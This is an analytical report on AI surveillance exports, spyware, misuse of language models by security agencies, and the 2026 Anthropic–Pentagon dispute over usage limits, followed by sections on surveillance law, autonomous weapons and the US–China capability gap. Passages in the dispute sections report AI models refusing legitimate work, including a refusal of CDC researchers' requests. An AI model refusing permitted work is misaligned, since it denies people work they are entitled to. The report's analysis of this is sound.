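It is hard to tell whether such systems suppress protest, because police buy them where they expect unrest. To address this problem, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used variation in the weather. They collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. The researchers then identified the weather conditions that usually accompanied unrest and tested whether those conditions had less effect on unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

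Such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much places differ). When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. AI that other public bodies such as hospitals and schools had bought made no clear difference, so general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. A year after buying the software, police also hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of them desk jobs, which is some evidence for Anthropic's prediction.

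This is unusually good evidence on a secretive subject, but it has weaknesses. The main estimate is barely statistically significant under some choices of control variables. It also relies on news coverage from a heavily censored country, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

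Their findings on companies are more directly relevant to trade. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on domestic repression in China therefore helps fund products that Chinese companies later sell abroad.

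### Who sells to whom

Steven Feldstein compiled an early worldwide index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) and found such systems in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32. But 51% of advanced democracies used these systems, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that a government's military spending predicted adoption better than its political system did. The political scientist Sheena Greitens put the number of countries with Chinese policing platforms higher, at over 80 by late 2019 (Asia Policy Program, *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China*, 2021).

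Feldstein's 2022 update, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, raised the total to 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. However, his index records only whether a country has a system, so a few smart cameras in a French town count as much as the whole apparatus in Xinjiang. The trade publication IPVM objected to this in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, saying that the 2019 index misjudged how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do. IPVM also found basic errors in the lists of key companies, and Feldstein corrected some of them. The index is better evidence of how widely suppliers have spread than of how much surveillance people live under.

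Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started with Feldstein's sources and added deals from company websites, news reports and a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, and the United States came second with 215. To separate politics from ordinary trade, they compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, and allowed for distance and the size of each economy.

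China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its sales of other advanced products. The equivalent American figure was close to zero. None of the other Chinese technologies tested individually showed the same bias.

China's share of the market is smaller than this may suggest. Among the hundred largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies had made an average of 8.5 deals each, 2.2 with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones. About two-thirds were with sellers in other countries. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals.

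These counts have gaps. The researchers knew the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they usually could not tell a small installation from a national network. American companies may also not disclose embarrassing customers, though the results barely changed when the researchers left the United States out of the comparison. The data stop in 2021, before language models were good enough to matter.

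### Do sellers spread repression?

China's sales could follow this pattern because China draws its customers towards repression, or because repressive governments seek out Chinese products. The timing of purchases supports the second explanation. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Imports did not rise before the unrest. There was no such association in mature democracies, or for imports of American surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to purchases of Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that governments facing unrest were looking for several means of control.

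Beraja and his co-authors also measured the quality of elections, using an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and election monitoring. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Imports from the United States were associated with a decline of about the same size, although that estimate was less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no consistent decline.

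This comparison comes closest to showing whether it matters which country a repressive government buys from. It covers too few countries, with margins of error too wide, to establish that Chinese and American systems do equal harm, but it doesn't support the idea that American ones do less. The researchers interpret both the imports and the worsening elections as results of a government's decision to tighten control. They found that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers, but that difference could have many causes.

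Sellers still affect which governments acquire the technology, and they may also affect how it is used. Feldstein noted in his 2019 index that Chinese sales pitches often come with cheap loans, and that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not otherwise have acquired the technology. By 2022, state subsidies had helped the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua win nearly 40% of the world market for surveillance cameras. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, but Huawei denied it.

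*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found that countries are more likely to adopt Chinese systems if they matter strategically to China, but also if they have high crime rates. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that buyers have their own ambitions, while Beijing's promotion shapes what they adopt. Beraja and his co-authors found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, so foreign aid is a poor explanation for these purchases.

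Most plausibly, the wish to repress usually comes from the buyer, and China makes it cheaper to act on. If so, ending Chinese exports would do the most good in poor countries that depend on Chinese loans. It would do much less in a rich country such as Saudi Arabia, where Feldstein lists the suppliers as Huawei for "safe cities", the British arms company BAE for mass surveillance and Japan's NEC for facial recognition cameras.

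Buying a surveillance system also doesn't guarantee that it will work. After Pakistan's authorities installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose. People whom Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described the Chinese equipment there as "security theater". These examples are about crime, and a system that doesn't reduce crime might still frighten protesters. But Feldstein quotes Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China is "thin to nonexistent". The findings of *AI-tocracy* come from China, where the police have far more data and trained staff than most foreign buyers do.

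### American technology in China

China's repressive government was itself once a customer of companies in a democracy. In September 2025 the Associated Press (2025) reported that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years, selling billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies. The suppliers included Amazon, IBM and Dell (Kang, 2025).

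IBM's i2 does the linking in the third step of a surveillance system. According to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, leaked emails show that IBM's agents in China sold i2 to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and many other police units during the 2010s. The AP also reported that one of these agents, Landasoft, copied i2 and based a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang on it. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. It called any dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had no knowledge of, or control over, any present abuse.

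"Designed and built" is a strong claim that probably fits the 2000s better than the present, since Chinese companies now make most of the equipment Chinese police need. Even so, a seller in a democracy supplied a critical part of the system that the argument for a democratic lead uses as its main warning.

American law did little to prevent these sales. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, Congress banned exports of police equipment to China, but the ban covered specialised products and not most general-purpose computers and software. Most of the companies the AP named replied that they comply with US export law, which may well be true. Warnings from Congress and journalists did not stop the trade either. The US government restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and eight Chinese technology companies, including Hikvision, in October 2019, when the camps had been operating for more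 than two years.

Publicity sometimes worked faster. In February 2019, after press reports and pressure from human rights groups, Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling its DNA equipment in Xinjiang, but Chinese police kept getting the company's products through intermediaries. After the AP's investigation, Senator Josh Hawley complained that technology companies were not cooperating with Congress and said "eventually we're going to have to subpoena these people", according to Value the Markets' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*. In a democracy, legislators can threaten companies with subpoenas and reporters can prompt them to do so, but in this case the reporting and the threat both came long after the sales.

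### Spyware

Repressive governments are also eager buyers of commercial spyware, although its main sellers are in democracies. The software gives a government secret access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. In 2023 Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Of these, 44 were autocracies, and 56 of the 74 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

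Israel's best-known spyware company, NSO Group, needs a licence from the defence ministry for each export, so its sales to customers including Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Hungary had official approval. NSO's policy required customers to use its Pegasus program only against crime and terrorism, but in July 2021 an international group of journalists showed how governments had used it against reporters, activists and politicians. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that November, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37.

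WhatsApp also sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 phones, and in May 2025 an American jury awarded it about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. Around the same time, American investors bought control of NSO. In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware business. Press freedom and independent courts gave victims remedies that they would struggle to find against a Chinese supplier. But the official restrictions depended on governments that also wanted the technology and could loosen them.

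### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees protested, and in May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

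After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to review the matter again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Large technology companies have rarely withdrawn services from a friendly democracy's military over surveillance.

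No law required Microsoft to make this decision, which it based on company policy and evidence from journalists. Microsoft says that it respects customers' privacy and did not look at the content the unit had stored, so it could not easily have discovered the recordings itself. Employees pressed it to act for more than a year, and Microsoft fired several of them for their protests. The decision probably had little effect on the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's servers instead. Microsoft also continued to sell other services to the Israeli military.

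The case shows a limit of the argument that democracies set better norms because their governments answer to voters. Most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections. A government that answers to its own voters may still have little electoral reason to protect the people it watches elsewhere. American voters may likewise give their government little reason to protect the foreign customers of American companies.

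### Language models since 2025

There is much less evidence about language models than about cameras, and a good deal of it comes from developers' reports on misuse of their own products. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging software meant to monitor social media for discussion of Chinese politics and protests in the West. The users claimed that the software sent its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not verify this. The software appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

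In October 2025 OpenAI described other accounts that it linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. The model would combine the linking and flagging steps that police already use in Xinjiang. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user connected to Chinese law enforcement had recorded details of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad, in which operators posed as American immigration officials.

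OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it gains when US officials worry about Chinese misuse of AI. Its reports are good evidence that some Chinese officials want to use language models this way, but they reveal little about how common the practice is or whether other governments do the same. Outside researchers have found signs of larger projects. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what their speakers say online.

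China is not alone in this. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about the people under surveillance. The unit used material it already held and had help from reservists who worked for technology companies in civilian life.

OpenAI caught its users because they typed their plans into a model it hosted. A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in a developer's misuse report, whether an American or a Chinese company made the model.

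## To whom does advanced AI answer inside a democracy?

The second premise is that democracies set better norms because their governments answer to voters. But voters are separated from an AI model by a legislature, an executive, courts, the agency that uses the model and the company that makes it. Each of these institutions can forbid some uses of AI, or fail to. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested most of them. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to give the courts its internal records.

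### The chain from voter to model

Voters can remove a government, but they cannot forbid a particular use of AI. Every two years Americans choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, immigration and much else. They also cannot punish conduct they do not know about, and the government keeps many military and intelligence uses of AI secret.

Congress has the widest power. It can ban a use, refuse to pay for it or demand reports, and its laws bind agencies and companies. But when the dispute began, it had not banned autonomous weapons or limited the use of AI to analyse data that the government lawfully holds about Americans. Secrecy also weakens Congress. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew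 this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so until June, when Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed the collection.

A president can forbid uses of AI by executive order, and the same president or the next one can permit them again. Emergency laws add to this power. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president make companies fill government orders before others in the name of national defence. Congress can vote to end a declared national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending the emergency may take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

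Courts can stop illegal acts and make officials explain themselves, but only after someone who has been harmed sues. People under secret surveillance rarely find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

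Agencies have their own rules, lawyers and inspectors general, who investigate misconduct. But agency leaders can rewrite the rules, and the president can fire the inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. He also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum.

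A company can refuse to sell its AI to a government agency or attach conditions to the sale, but it has no mandate from voters, and a competitor may accept the customer it turns away. The company can also train its model to refuse certain requests. These refusals work even when nobody outside the agency is watching, and they would matter most if a leader tried to use AI to seize power. But a model often can't tell who is asking or why, so it may also refuse legitimate work.

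### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship developed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic gained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

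Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it. If officials had broken either limit, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

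Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

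Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. The Pentagon completed the paperwork in early March, relying on a four-page memo from Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memo, he told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

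### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract excerpts it published allow use for all lawful purposes but cite limits in existing law and policy, including the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI said these references fixed the rules as they stood, so later changes in policy would not loosen the contract. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances.

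Critics saw gaps in the wording on surveillance. In early March, Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement and said the Pentagon had agreed to new language barring the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

OpenAI's technical controls could prove more useful than Anthropic's written limits, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's controls work, and the company has published only parts of the contract. Anthropic's punishment is also harder to explain as a disagreement over surveillance alone, since the Pentagon soon gave OpenAI a written limit on the same subject.

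### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a global supply chain. The government first told Lin that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed it had no such access, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The record showed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it.

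Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by seeking to make an example of it for criticising them in public. She also held that they had denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. Under her ruling, the Pentagon was still free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, as it had been throughout.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the other statute. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

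The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers tampering by "any person", not just an adversary (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*), so the majority did not need to find a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would block work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary.

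The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim Anthropic supposedly made that a planned operation would break its terms. Lin found that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She found only that an unnamed executive had asked questions about what was apparently the same operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and Lin attributed it to the company's public statements.

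Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings remained in force in late November 2026. The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ.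 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

These cases give the second premise some support. A judge blocked a presidential order within a month, a company continued to criticise the government while suing it, and the public can read the officials' emails. An AI developer in China could not expect any of this. But the D.C. Circuit's decision, if it stands, weakens two links in the chain, the company and the model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a power associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. A developer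 that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks would have to consider that the refusal could be grounds for exclusion.

The checks that helped Anthropic also had little to do with elections, since it was an appointed judge who restrained an elected president. If democracies do set better norms for AI, the division of power may be a bigger reason than elections.

### The case for letting the government decide

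Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" should not determine what the armed forces do. The argument is serious because Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that restricts the military for good reasons today may do so for bad ones under its next owner. The armed forces also buy software from many suppliers. If each supplier set its own rules of war, commanders would have to know which missions each model could be used for.

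The Pentagon also worried about what would happen during an operation. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but an officer under attack might reasonably see it as a danger. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to such uncertainty, though he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

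These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they don't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military, which even the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not allow.

The argument also depends on "lawful" being a firm limit set by somebody other than the officials who want to act. The executive often decides in secret what is lawful, and courts review the decision years later or never. For years after 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a section of the Patriot Act. Government lawyers considered this lawful, and a secret court approved it. In 2015, two years after Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

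Michael still defended the designation in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits the company refused to drop.

### What surveillance law leaves open

Anthropic's best argument is that the law has not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But no federal statute defines "mass surveillance", and agencies can lawfully do many of the things the phrase suggests.

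Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024. Agencies may not target Americans, but they collect messages that Americans send to targets. The FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name, usually without a warrant.

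In April 2022 the surveillance court described a series of improper searches by the FBI. One covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and others looked for people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that warrantless searches in one terrorism case had violated the Constitution.

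Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell this data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Several agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. According to a report for the director of national intelligence, released in 2023, such data cover nearly everyone and can reveal sensitive details of their lives. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data for which they would otherwise need a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill.

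An agency could now buy location histories, add browsing records and public posts, and have an AI model write a profile of every person in a city. Each step might be lawful, but no analyst could have done the work by hand. In a 2012 case about tracking cars, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month used to take a team of officers. Language models remove a similar practical limit on reading and connecting what people write.

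So Anthropic was right that "all lawful uses" could include something most people would call mass surveillance. But its contract was a poor substitute for a statute, because it bound only one supplier and the Pentagon could buy from another. A law covering data the government buys would bind every agency and supplier, and voters could hold Congress responsible for it.

### Autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans weapons that choose their own targets. The main American rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander might exercise judgment by deciding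 where and when to activate the weapon, and against what kinds of target.

Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has performed reliably in realistic tests and that its use would comply with the laws of war. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it about changes to the directive, but the Pentagon can make them without a congressional vote.

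Anthropic's limit went further by keeping Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare altogether. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might become vital to national defence, but said that present models were not reliable enough and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. A developer often knows more than its customer about how its model fails. But missiles and drone swarms can arrive faster than people can respond, and a country that always waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

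Engineers can measure reliability, so the Pentagon's own tests could settle part of this disagreement, but not how many mistaken deaths are acceptable. Under the current rules, a few officials decide that, and most of the people killed by mistake would be foreigners.

### People without a vote

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and American law protects them much less than it protects Americans. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Section 702 makes the same distinction by allowing agencies to target only foreigners abroad. When agencies collect communications overseas without help from companies in the United States, they mostly follow a 1981 presidential order and don't need court approval to target foreigners.

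The companies' limits follow this pattern. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its military policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and some collection. OpenAI's added wording also protects Americans. Judging by the companies' descriptions, neither contract would stop an agency from using a model to profile the population of a foreign city. Of the two limits Anthropic defended, only the one on autonomous weapons did much to protect foreigners.

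Europeans cannot vote in American elections, but their courts and the size of their market have won them some protection from American surveillance. The EU's highest court struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too few rights. American companies needed those transfers, so in October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to keep surveillance necessary and proportionate, and created a new body to review complaints from people in approved countries. The approved countries include the EU's members and Britain, but not India, Nigeria or Brazil, and any president can revoke the order.

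Democracies can extend legal protections to foreigners as well as citizens. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the foreign intelligence service must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad, and parliament had to rewrite the law. The service still spies on foreigners, but under stricter rules and with more independent review. The second premise would be considerably stronger for people outside the United States if American law worked the same way.

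Most people outside the United States currently depend on American restraint that they can't enforce. For example, they had no vote on the June 2026 order about foreign access to American models. A free press and independent courts sometimes help them, as they did against spyware companies, but the US government answers to Americans and doesn't have to protect anyone else.

### How democratic is the United States now?

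The premise also depends on American institutions staying democratic. Two organisations publish the best-known ratings of democracy. V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand experts to score countries on questions such as whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. Usually at least five experts answer each question for each country and year, and a statistical model adjusts for those who are habitually strict or lenient. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive.

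In its March 2026 report, V-Dem said that the American score had fallen by about 24% in 2025, and that the country had dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem did not class the United States as a liberal democracy. It classed the country as an electoral democracy, which holds free elections but has weaker checks on the government. The scores for elections were fairly stable, and much of the fall came from weaker limits on the president, especially by Congress.

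Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, uses a simpler method. Its analysts and advisers score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. In its 2026 report, Freedom House gave the United States 81, down from 84 a year earlier and from the low 90s in the early 2010s. It still rates the country as free. China has scored 9 in recent editions.

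Both ratings depend on expert judgement, and experts may be influenced by alarming news or their own politics. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found in a 2024 paper that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss less visible changes, such as pressure on judges and the press. The size of the American decline is therefore uncertain, and the two organisations' figures differ widely partly because they measure different things. But both organisations report a decline, and Lin's findings about Anthropic describe the kind of retaliation against a critic that would lower a country's score.

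The United States remains far more democratic than China by either measure, but the decline matters for how long that will be true. A president who faces weak resistance from Congress inherits every surveillance tool and weapon that earlier governments acquired, along with any lead in AI. Supporters of a democratic lead therefore need American institutions to hold for as long as the lead lasts. They have the most to gain from statutes on government purchases of data and on autonomous weapons, because a president could not repeal them alone.

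## How large is the American lead, and can it be kept?

The best-documented estimates from 2026 put the leading Chinese AI models about four to eight months behind the leading American ones. Chinese developers have stayed this close despite American chip controls, partly by getting round them. The third premise, that the United States and its allies can keep the lead, therefore depends on how long a lead they need and on how well the controls work.

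### Estimates in months

To measure the lead in months, testers give many models the same tasks, find an earlier American model that did about as well as a new Chinese one, and compare the release dates. The results vary with the tasks and models they choose.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In data through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

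Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months for 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a fair guide to the gap between the United States and China, though it leaves out closed Chinese models. Epoch also gives the gap as eight points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so eight points would normally take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps, but the difference between them shows that any single estimate is rough.

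CAISI calculated the eight-month gap it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 with a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. An AI model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, so its chance is even when the two are equal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found a smaller gap for a model that the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, the gap was four months.

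Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

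The newest estimates suggest the gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published on 27 November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of nine months is a projection that assumes Chinese developers will have trouble getting chips and distilling American models.

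### Why a gap in months can mislead

Some reports describe near parity. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence in October, based on the LiveBench benchmark. But Bloomberg's analysts had put the gap at 9% in May, and at an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's and Bloomberg's estimates for that spring therefore differed widely.

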